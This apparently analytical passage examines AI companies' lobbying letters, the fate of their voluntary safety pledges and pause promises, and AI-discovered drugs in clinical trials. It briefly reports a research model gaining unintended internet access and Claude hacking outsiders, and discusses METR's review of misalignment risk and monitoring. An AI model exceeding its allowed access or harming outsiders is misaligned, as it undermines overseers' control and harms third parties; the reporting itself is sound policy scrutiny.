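Google did connect science to two of its requests. It asked for computing power, data and AI models for researchers, along with federal prizes for unsolved problems in the physical and life sciences. It also defended copyright exceptions for AI training, partly by arguing that AI can't search the scientific literature for new hypotheses without access to the papers. Both arguments are sound to a point, because the benefit depends on the thing requested. But the copyright argument supports only a small part of what Google wanted, which was an exception for all kinds of publicly available material. Congress could help science just as much with an exception for scientific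 papers alone.

Park's letter for OpenAI is the only one that rests mainly on science and medicine. It calls 2026 "the Year of AI and Science" and gives four cases in which the model GPT-5 had helped:

- It helped design a cloning method that made a laboratory process 79 times as efficient.
- From an unpublished chart, it took minutes to identify the likely cause of a change in immune cells that had puzzled scientists for months, and it suggested an experiment that confirmed the answer.
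- It supplied an idea for the last step of a mathematical proof.
- It helped researchers build a simplified model of fusion plasma, which cut some analyses from months to days.

Park reasoned that faster research would eventually bring faster access to "new lifesaving medicines", but that researchers lack the computing power to achieve this. Park concluded that the government should pay for access to advanced models, support data centers and help expand the grid.

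Nearly all the evidence supports the starting point. Even if all four cases hold up, none is a medicine, and Park did not discuss the animal experiments and human trials that Amodei regards as the slow part. For the step from research to medicines, he offered "we believe" and a survey in which more than seven in ten Americans said that new treatments take too long to reach the public. The survey is evidence that people want faster treatments, but not that AI will supply them. He wrote that few researchers have enough access to advanced models, but gave no number. On the grid, he compared the 429 gigawatts of capacity that China added in 2024 with America's 51, which is not evidence of how much electricity American scientists need.

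Some requests also fit the promise much better than others. Park proposed a "National Frontier AI Access Allocation", which would give university, nonprofit and national-laboratory researchers time on advanced AI systems, much as astronomers get time on a telescope. This would help if AI speeds up research, and although OpenAI would be an obvious supplier, the government could also buy from its rivals. The request for a bigger grid fits much less well, because most of what the grid would power has nothing to do with medicine. Park suggested that "a portion" of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data center project, might go to publicly funded researchers, but he didn't say how much.

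Park's December letter to OSTP director Michael Kratsios describes the benefits of AI but contains no warning about it. That is odd because Lehane had written to Kratsios in October about the need to test models for chemical and biological dangers, which come from the same abilities as the benefits.

### Why cures are scarce in the filings

Companies do not always cite medicine when they ask for power stations and data centers. Altman justified 10 gigawatts with a possible cure for cancer, but Lehane's October letter, which is mostly a request for infrastructure, mentions health care only in the paragraph about his company. Lehane set a target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, nearly twice what the country added in 2024. He supported it with jobs, factories, the "electron gap" with China and an internal estimate that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more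 than 5% to economic growth over three years. Anthropic had not used medicine to justify its 50 gigawatts either.

The subject of each letter explains more. OSTP asked about dominance in February 2025 and about regulation in September, and OpenAI wrote about those subjects. Park was writing about science policy, so he wrote about medicines. Google is the exception. It was also asked about dominance but opened with health care, perhaps because it could point to the Nobel Prize.

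OpenAI could choose its own subjects in its 2026 documents, and they suggest a further reason. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, OpenAI's summary of the April paper, lists scientific discovery last among its 11 economic ideas, after a public wealth fund, new taxes on capital and portable benefits. The scientific discovery idea is to set up AI-equipped laboratories around the country. The June list has sections on safety, young people, schools, jobs, deepfakes and energy, but none on health or science.

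Officials can do little in response to a promised cure. If a company says that AI will end Alzheimer's disease, the government can fund research or speed up drug approval, but AI companies have made few detailed proposals for either. By contrast, a warning about biological weapons leads directly to a testing program, and a claim about China leads to export controls. A company's policy office therefore has good reason to leave cures out of a short submission to government and let the chief executive talk about them.

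This is a small sample, and OpenAI wrote five of the eight documents. Letters are also only the visible part of lobbying. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists working on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). Medicine may well come up more often in their meetings than in the letters.

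### Testing in exchange for preemption

Lehane's March 2025 letter contains the most explicit bargain in these documents. He proposed that the government get information and access from AI companies "in exchange for providing the private sector relief" from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced so far that year.

Companies would cooperate with the government by keeping the Commerce Department informed about the risks and abilities of their systems "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", partly through testing at secure federal sites. Officials would compare American models with foreign ones, check the foreign ones for back doors, and coordinate standards for protecting frontier models.

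The companies would get a single "front door" to the government, classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to federal contracts, and protection for any information they shared. Participating companies would also get "liability protections", including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models.

Lehane conceded in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress, so the office he was writing to could support it but not grant it. If Congress passed it, a company facing a state lawsuit could cite it in court and have the case thrown out. The government would have no comparable legal claim against a company that held back. Lehane did not specify which models a company would have to share, how early, or how much testing it would have to allow, and he proposed no penalty for leaving the arrangement.

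If Congress accepts the deal, federal testers might find that a company's new model gives real help to someone making a nerve agent. The proposal would not require the company to fix the model or delay its release, and a state that would have required a safety plan no longer could. The testers could urge the company to act, and the government could use powers it had before the deal, such as those it used in June 2026 to restrict foreign users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A responsible company would fix the model, but it would presumably have done so without preemption.

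The proposal still gives companies some incentive to take part, because any that refused would remain subject to state law. Lehane made this condition plainer in October, when he proposed preemption "if companies partner with the CAISI", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had replaced the AI Safety Institute. This incentive makes the bargain better than simply abolishing state rules, but it works only as long as states have rules that companies want to escape. If Congress preempted those rules for everybody, companies would lose this reason to volunteer. Lehane also never defined what counts as partnering, so a company could sign an agreement, hand over an old model once a year and claim the protection.

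OpenAI was also asking for something in return for access it had already partly promised. In 2023 it told the White House that it would have outsiders test its systems before release, and it later made a voluntary agreement with the federal testers. The 2025 plan might have given officials deeper access than they had before, but the text set no minimum, so nobody could know.

The size of the relief is also unclear. The 781 figure covers bills on any AI subject, and most bills never become law. Lehane's detailed request was only for preemption of rules on frontier model security, and his example was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed the previous September. In October he said states could be useful "laboratories" on child safety, AI education and job training.

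Some of the October requests are easier to defend. Testing whether a model will help with chemical weapons can count as an export of sensitive technology if a foreign employee takes part, and testing whether it will produce images of child abuse can break the law. Lehane wanted general export permission for work with vetted staff, and immunity from prosecution for child-safety tests done under strict containment and approved protocols. Both would remove obstacles to tests that companies pledge to do. He also wanted to exempt sensitive technical data that companies share with CAISI from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government records. Companies would probably share more as a result, but outsiders would find it harder to learn the test results.

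### The case for one federal rule

The companies' best argument is that the federal government is better able to do the testing. What governments know about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is largely secret, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that nobody outside the federal government has the same expertise. A state agency in Sacramento or Albany can demand a safety plan, but it can't judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen goes beyond what a trained scientist could already find.

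They also have a point about timing, because if legislators write today's tests into law, the law may soon require companies to run useless ones. Lehane therefore wanted any federal rules to set goals, refer to standards that experts keep updating, and expire unless Congress renews them. For similar reasons, Anthropic wanted the government to learn to test before deciding whether to require testing. An important difference is that Anthropic told officials under what circumstances the voluntary stage should end.

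Google applied the argument to other countries, proposing that each developer's home government run narrow, rigorous assessments that other governments would accept, so that companies could "test once, run everywhere". This would avoid a lot of duplicated work, and a small country might be better off relying on American tests than attempting its own. But Google wanted the American evaluations to be voluntary, so other governments would be accepting the results of a program that developers could choose not to join.

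The weakest argument against state rules concerns China. American states have trouble enforcing laws against Chinese developers, but so does Congress, so the argument applies equally to federal rules. Neither OpenAI nor Google estimated the cost of complying with differing state laws, which would have helped officials judge how serious the problem was.

The rest of the case justifies putting a federal body in charge of national security tests, but not canceling the states' rules before Congress has written its own. The argument that "one rule is better than fifty" requires an actual federal rule, and in March 2025 OpenAI was proposing a voluntary program. Preemption had failed twice in Congress by April 2026, according to TechCentral.ie. Lehane could have answered much of this objection by proposing that preemption lapse if companies withheld their models or the government stopped paying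 for the tests.

### How OpenAI's request has changed

OpenAI has since moved much of the way toward that position. Its April 2026 paper proposed preparing for a time when a small set of very capable models would require audits before and after release. It also discussed incident reports and "containment playbooks", which are plans for dealing with dangerous systems that nobody can easily recall. Sim, in *OpenAI’s Guide to Building an Open Economy and Resilient Society*, quotes the paper's warning that economic gains might concentrate in "firms like OpenAI".

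Reactions to OpenAI's paper were mixed. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reported that some critics thought the ideas were a cover for "regulatory nihilism". The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) noted that the company was preparing to sell shares and described the paper as partly an attempt to influence regulation before it affected OpenAI. OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and did not commit to supporting any particular bill, which made the paper hard to use against the company later.

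The June list is much more specific. OpenAI backs three state measures by name, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and praises their requirements for public reporting, whistleblower protection and enforceable accountability. It says state laws of this kind can reduce fragmentation, whereas 15 months earlier it had warned that 781 bills threatened to bog down innovation. It wants Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, and it supports preemption of state laws on the same risks only "with a comprehensive federal framework in place".

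This is a better bargain than the March 2025 one, because the federal duty would come before the states lost their powers. However, OpenAI wants a law requiring CAISI to carry out evaluations, and it doesn't say what a company would have to do if its model did badly.

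## How far the safety pledges have been kept

No federal law yet requires a company to act on a bad test result, so officials reading these requests have to judge the companies by how well they have kept their earlier pledges. The voluntary commitments of July 2023 are a good place to start because researchers have had time to check them.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed how well the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 kept their commitments. The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators. Each was an excerpt from the original text that a company either met or didn't. The seventh commitment, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances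 privacy and protects children. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

The assessment counted only what each company had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. A company got a zero where no published evidence was found.

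On average the companies met about 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, 25 of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, met four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

The companies did worst on their pledge to protect model weights, with an average score of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero. This is one of the more important pledges because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Only Anthropic had published any sign of a program to detect insider threats.

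The 17% score measures how much outsiders can find out about how companies guard their weights, which is almost nothing. It is weak evidence of how well they guard them. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and describing security in detail may help a thief. Some of the 11 also had little to guard, since several mostly don't develop models and Meta gave away the weights of its main models.

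The method also favors the companies. They averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them passed automatically because they made no models that generate either. Meta passed the criterion for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there. All 16 companies passed the criterion for describing what their models can do, which is also advertising. Since nobody recorded what the companies were doing before they signed, Wang and colleagues couldn't tell how much the commitments had changed their behavior.

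The eighth commitment contains the promise of benefit, and its indicator is easy to meet. A company passes if it supports research on problems such as early cancer detection, even if the company detects no cancer.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and much harsher. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators. The experts used public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

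| Company | 2023 commitments met, on public evidence to the end of 2024 | AI Safety Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F |

The two exercises put the same three companies on top, but they don't independently confirm each other, because both reward companies that publish a lot. The grades are also judgments, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several panel members are prominent voices on the dangers of advanced AI. Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the method penalizes developers who release their weights and leave safety controls to the customer. That may explain some of Mistral's F, but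 xAI, a closed American company, also got an F.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels, and all four have since weakened or dropped the pledge. Sabina Nong, who led the institute's evidence-gathering, told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that Anthropic and OpenAI made their pauses depend on what competitors do, while Google DeepMind and Meta "voided those commitments entirely". Reviewers described this as moving the goalposts.

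Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a joint pause in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers would take effect only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms they could verify. Nobody has defined what would start or end such a pause.

Between 2024 and 2026 these four companies also gradually reversed their earlier bans on military uses and sought defense contracts. Anthropic kept two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass domestic surveillance. Asked about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children at a school in Iran, Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He also said that such a use would not cross Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Nong criticizes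 companies for defining these limits by kind of use, regardless of the outcome, which lets a company keep its pledge while its model contributes to a disaster.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented of the withdrawn pledges. The first version, from September 2023, consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to give real help with a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place against misuse and theft. The policy called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined.

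The promise to pause followed from these rules. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outran its safety procedures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, says the promise covered releasing models as well as developing them.

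Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Anthropic now keeps one list of measures it will take whatever other companies do and another of stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and how well its safeguards handle them, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. The company had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

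Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a line. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Second, Washington had turned toward competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, a single company might find the highest safeguards impossible. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND concluded that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

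Anthropic added that it could have filled in the blank levels with rules that were easy to meet, but that this would have betrayed the purpose of the policy. It deserves some credit for rejecting that option, publishing its reasons and keeping the old versions online, because outsiders would have found a quiet redefinition of ASL-4 much harder to notice.

The last reason is a strange one for dropping a pause, because the original rule required the company to stop when it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The argument depends on Amodei's premise that stopping alone is useless because others will carry on. Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise. It says it realized then that a single company would probably be unable to meet the later levels, and hoped that governments would have stepped in by the time they mattered.

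Anthropic could reply that a lone pledge was worth making in 2023, when it might have set a standard for everyone, but is not worth keeping now that governments haven't followed. This position is coherent, and if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, pausing alone might make things worse. But the same reasoning would justify dropping any burdensome pledge that rivals don't share, so outsiders can't easily tell which remaining pledges will last.

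Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard every lab's pledges as worthless. It is probably more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew its commitments, since nothing on the public record shows it continuing to train a model when its own policy required a pause. However, the difference matters little to an official who had relied on the promise.

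### What METR made of the replacement

Risk Reports now serve part of the purpose intended for the pause, so their quality matters. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of one section of Anthropic's report. Anthropic claimed in that section that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers didn't intend.

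METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

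Anthropic let a critic see unflattering material and publish a verdict on it, which few companies in any industry do voluntarily. The verdict is still worrying because models are quickly becoming more capable, and limited capability is the one protection that won't last. Anthropic's February announcement set no consequence for a bad review. The company hopes that publicizing gaps in its safeguards will lead to better policy.

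### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a trial version of its safety framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) studied the second version with a method from design research for examining how strongly an object directs what people do. They sorted the framework's clauses by whether OpenAI demands a safety measure, requests it, encourages it or merely allows it.

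One analysis found that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requests safety practices but does not demand any. OpenAI gives priority to testing for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints the group's members, can reject its advice and can decide without it. A committee of the board oversees those decisions. The chief executive also has more room to release a dangerous model if other developers have already released similar ones.

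The finding that nothing is guaranteed follows almost automatically from the method, because Coggins and colleagues count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and no voluntary policy could pass that test. They describe OpenAI's framework as materially nothing more than a PDF file. They also fault OpenAI for giving low priority to 21 of 24 categories in a list of AI risks, but these include discrimination and environmental harm. OpenAI wrote the framework for disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a company can reasonably deal with other harms elsewhere.

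Their point about the chief executive is much stronger because it concerns who decides, which a company could change immediately without any new law. The Future of Life Institute separately recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the advisory group.

By early 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks had become more alike than their reputations suggest. Under both, management decides whether to go ahead, and the company can loosen its rules in response to a rival's conduct. OpenAI added the exception for rivals in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy. Anthropic promises to give outsiders more to read.

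### Pauses, delays and other costly choices

OpenAI's behavior in 2026 was in some ways better than its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) reported that the company was pausing for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When it resumed, it cut frontier training off from the live internet and set up a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

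OpenAI paused twice without waiting for competitors, even though it had hedged its promise to pause. This is the best evidence against the view that companies will never slow down voluntarily. But companies once promised to pause until their safeguards were good enough, however long that took. The September pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI itself decided when the problem was over.

The clearest case of a kept pledge is Anthropic's defense against biological weapons. In May 2025 the company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, including the costly filters described earlier, although it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold set by its policy. Anthropic says that other companies have since adopted similar filters. Krishan writes that none of the nine companies in the index runs trials of whether its models make real-world harm easier, which is hard to reconcile with the laboratory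 trial that Anthropic describes. The panel may have defined such trials more narrowly.

Some critics think Anthropic has gone too far on biology. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* calls its approach a mixture of ungrounded rhetoric, poor execution and fear-mongering, and warns that it could lead to heavy-handed regulation. If that is right, the company has kept its safety pledge at the expense of the scientists it promises to help. The pledge and the promise conflict because filters that block dangerous biology will also block some legitimate biology.

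Companies also cite delayed releases. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the technology was safe. OpenAI spent about as long testing GPT-4. Outsiders can't see how much of that time went to safety and how much to finishing the product.

In October 2026, Amodei gave a fuller list while defending Anthropic's record over the past year in an exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. He named its support for California's SB 53, its biological filters, the delayed release of its Mythos model, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, its long public reports on its models, a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its clash with the Department of War. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and discusses the exchange.

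Anthropic's clash with the Department of War is probably the hardest item to explain as self-interest. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and it lost the contract. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Hegseth responded by announcing that he was directing his department to designate it a supply chain risk.

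Much of the rest of Amodei's list is advocacy or generosity, which is little evidence of whether Anthropic keeps its pledges. Some of Calvin's complaints also have little to do with pledges. He cited Anthropic's $500 billion in deals for computing power and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, which Anthropic had not promised to avoid and which Amodei called ordinary business. Two of his other complaints do concern pledges. One was that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. The other was about a second, weaker document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which he said contains no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.

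Amodei also conceded that Anthropic could have handled three episodes better. In one, the company wrote to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and blamed a misconfiguration rather than the model's goals. It later walked back the letter. Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's decisions in several cases, though he doesn't regard Amodei's examples as schemes. He thinks Anthropic can be the best of the available companies and still fall short of what the situation requires.

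### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of academics, activists and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", uses its safety image to court investors, employees and the public, and is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement.

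Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023. People who want to halt AI development signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. In *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week and reported that the share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record.

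Anthropic did weaken its pledges, as the signatories say, but not "quietly", since it announced and explained the change on its website. The signatories also single out Anthropic, although the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had ranked it first four months earlier and Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their pause pledges altogether. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and one of the seven reviewers, David Krueger, both signed. This is consistent with the ranking, because Anthropic came first with only a C+, and a company can rank first without being safe. The signatories say they chose Anthropic because it alone sells itself as the safety company and profits from that reputation.

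The charge of racing is a disagreement about strategy that the evidence on pledges can't settle. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to raise standards across the industry, a process he calls a "race to the top". He has some evidence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. But companies can also follow each other in weakening their commitments, and by the summer of 2026 all three had retreated from the same promise.

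### Which pledges hold

The evidence suggests that companies mostly keep pledges that require little of them and that outsiders can easily check, but it covers only a few companies and about three years. All 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments described what their models could do, and all joined a forum for sharing information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave government testers access to their models.

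Publishing a safety framework has become normal. The International AI Safety Report counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2026). California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish them, and the Future of Life Institute saw companies issuing fuller ones as legal deadlines approached. Anthropic describes these laws as requiring a company to have a framework and publish it, so a company could presumably weaken its framework and still comply.

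Even disclosure that takes little effort can decline when no law requires it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers became less transparent about their largest models in 2025, after improving the year before.

The four leading companies withdrew a promise to pause while rivals continued, along with bans that kept them out of a military market their rivals were entering. Cost alone doesn't explain which pledges were dropped, because Anthropic kept pledges that required expensive filters and lost it a Pentagon contract. A company can budget for a filter that takes 5% of its running costs, but not for a pause of unknown length that might lose it its place among the leaders. OpenAI's two pauses fit this explanation because they were short and OpenAI controlled when they ended.

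If this is right, laws would make the most difference to the pledges that companies are least able to keep alone. Tegmark drew that conclusion when he told Krishan that only binding standards for everyone could work, and Anthropic's account of why it dropped the pause also suggests this.

In September 2026 Altman matched Anthropic's new pledge on outside auditors, according to IBTimes UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026), though critics doubted that the rest of the industry would adopt broader measures. Both companies will probably keep the pledge, because auditors are cheap for companies of this size and anyone can see whether they have been hired. It is much less certain that either company would stop training a model because an auditor told it to.

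## What has reached patients

No AI-discovered drug had won approval in the United States or the European Union by 25 November 2026, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, an anonymous website with an evident slant. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a more neutral source, also lists no full approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The lack of approved AI-designed drugs is only limited evidence against the companies' promises. Altman was promising help with cancer in 2023, and a drug that entered its first human trial that year would normally still be years from approval. A fairer test is how AI-designed drugs perform in trials compared with other drugs, and enough of them have now entered trials to give a partial answer.

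### From target to approved drug

Researchers usually begin by choosing a target, most often a protein they think drives a disease. They look for a molecule that acts on it, adjust the molecule until it is stable and can reach the right tissue, and test it in animals. Human trials follow in three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests whether it works in large groups.

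The trial figures below are FDA figures reported by AIAIAI.FYI. The discovery times come from BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

| Step | Typical size and length | Share of drugs that go on | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, up to choosing a candidate | 2.5 to 4 years | Most ideas fail | 12 to 18 months at one leading company |
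| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, several months | About 70% | Perhaps more drugs pass |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients, several months to 2 years | About 33% | No clear change |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients, 1 to 4 years | About 25% to 30% | Too few drugs to tell |

The longest trials in this table add up to less than seven years, but clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development From First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies. Much of the difference is time spent waiting, which has grown. The median was 8.9 years in 2024, and enrollment time rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months within a year, according to an IQVIA executive's article in Applied Clinical Trials, *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The gaps between one trial and the next also grew by three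 months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

This slowdown is not evidence against AI, because a drug that finished in 2025 had typically entered trials around 2015, when few companies made much use of AI. The same delay means that any gain from AI will take a long time to appear in approvals.

Failure matters even more than time. If 100 drugs enter phase 1 and the FDA's rates hold, about 70 reach phase 2, 23 reach phase 3 and 6 succeed there. If AI raised the phase 1 pass rate to 87%, about the best figure anyone has reported for it, about 8 drugs would succeed instead of 6. Doubling the phase 2 pass rate would give nearly 13. A paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that modeled such improvements more carefully also found that they help most around phase 2, according to David Shaywitz, a physician and drug-industry veteran who helped write it (Shaywitz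 2026, in *AI in Drug R&D*).

### The part that AI speeds up

AI has clearly shortened drug discovery. Insilico Medicine, a drug company listed in Hong Kong, took 12 to 18 months to go from starting a project to choosing a candidate, across 22 candidates. That saves one to three years. Since trials take another 10 years, the whole process becomes roughly 8% to 21% shorter, which would be welcome to patients but falls far short of a century of progress in a decade.

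Fast early research also doesn't guarantee that a drug will succeed. In January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo Dainippon announced that DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, had entered phase 1 after less than 12 months of exploratory research, compared with an industry average of about 4.5 years. It is widely considered the first AI-designed drug tested in humans. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that the developers abandoned it in 2022, although it had appeared safe.

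Shaywitz has a convincing explanation for why the gains are so uneven. AI does best when it has plenty of relevant data, a clear goal and quick, cheap feedback that researchers can trust. Finding a molecule that sticks to a protein meets these conditions because a laboratory can check the answer quickly, but finding out whether a drug helps patients does not, because the only sure check is a clinical trial. Chemists already know of more than a million molecules that act on some biological target, yet companies sell only a few thousand drugs, so finding such molecules much faster may do little to increase the number of drugs.

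Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, expects AI to transform health eventually, but she thinks too little is known about human biology. In her view, contrary to the popular vision, scientists have not yet recorded enough about disease for AI to find the cures in that record. Companies meanwhile concentrate on the biology they trust. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs under development in 2024 involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it.

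AI could also help to run trials by finding suitable patients, choosing hospitals and drafting documents for regulators. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital said he expected AI to take over statistics and medical writing, but not the hard work of opening hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients. IQVIA's executive is more hopeful that AI can cut the idle time between trials. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the idle time is real, and cutting it would not require new biology.

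### How many AI drugs there are

Nobody keeps an official list of drugs found with AI. The FDA does not record whether a company used AI to find a drug, so every count depends on who is counting and what they include.

The best recent count comes from an analysis that researchers presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that they found 117 "AI-enabled" treatments from 63 companies that had entered human trials by July 2025. Of these, 60 had completed phase 1 and only 8 had completed phase 2, and a treatment can complete a phase without passing it. The count is broad because "AI-enabled" covers both drugs that AI designed from scratch and drugs where it only sped up an existing search.

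Other counts differ for the same reason. In early 2026, one industry tracker counted more than 173 programs in trials, using its own classification. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* includes a drug only if AI chose both the target and the molecule, and finds only one that has reached phase 3. IntuitionLabs includes a drug if its maker credits AI with either finding the target or designing the molecule, which adds several more.

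Companies can claim a fuller pipeline under a loose definition, while a strict one supports the skeptics' case. The choice of definition will matter a great deal in early 2027, when the FDA is due to decide on a drug that meets only the loose one.

### Drugs that got furthest

That drug is zasocitinib, a treatment for the skin disease psoriasis. The American company Nimbus discovered it, and the Japanese company Takeda is developing it. In phase 3, zasocitinib beat an approved drug, which is a harder test than beating a placebo. The FDA has accepted the application for priority review.

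Zasocitinib's chemistry goes back to about 2016, when Nimbus used physics-based simulation, with some machine learning, against a target that scientists already knew. An approval in 2027 would come about 11 years after that work, which is an ordinary pace. The drug treats psoriasis but doesn't cure it. If it succeeds, some newspapers will probably call it the first AI drug. It may well turn out to be a very good drug, but it would still be weak evidence for what Amodei and Altman have promised.

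Rentosertib is a better test because Insilico says its AI picked both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule in under 18 months. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis, according to PharmaVoice.

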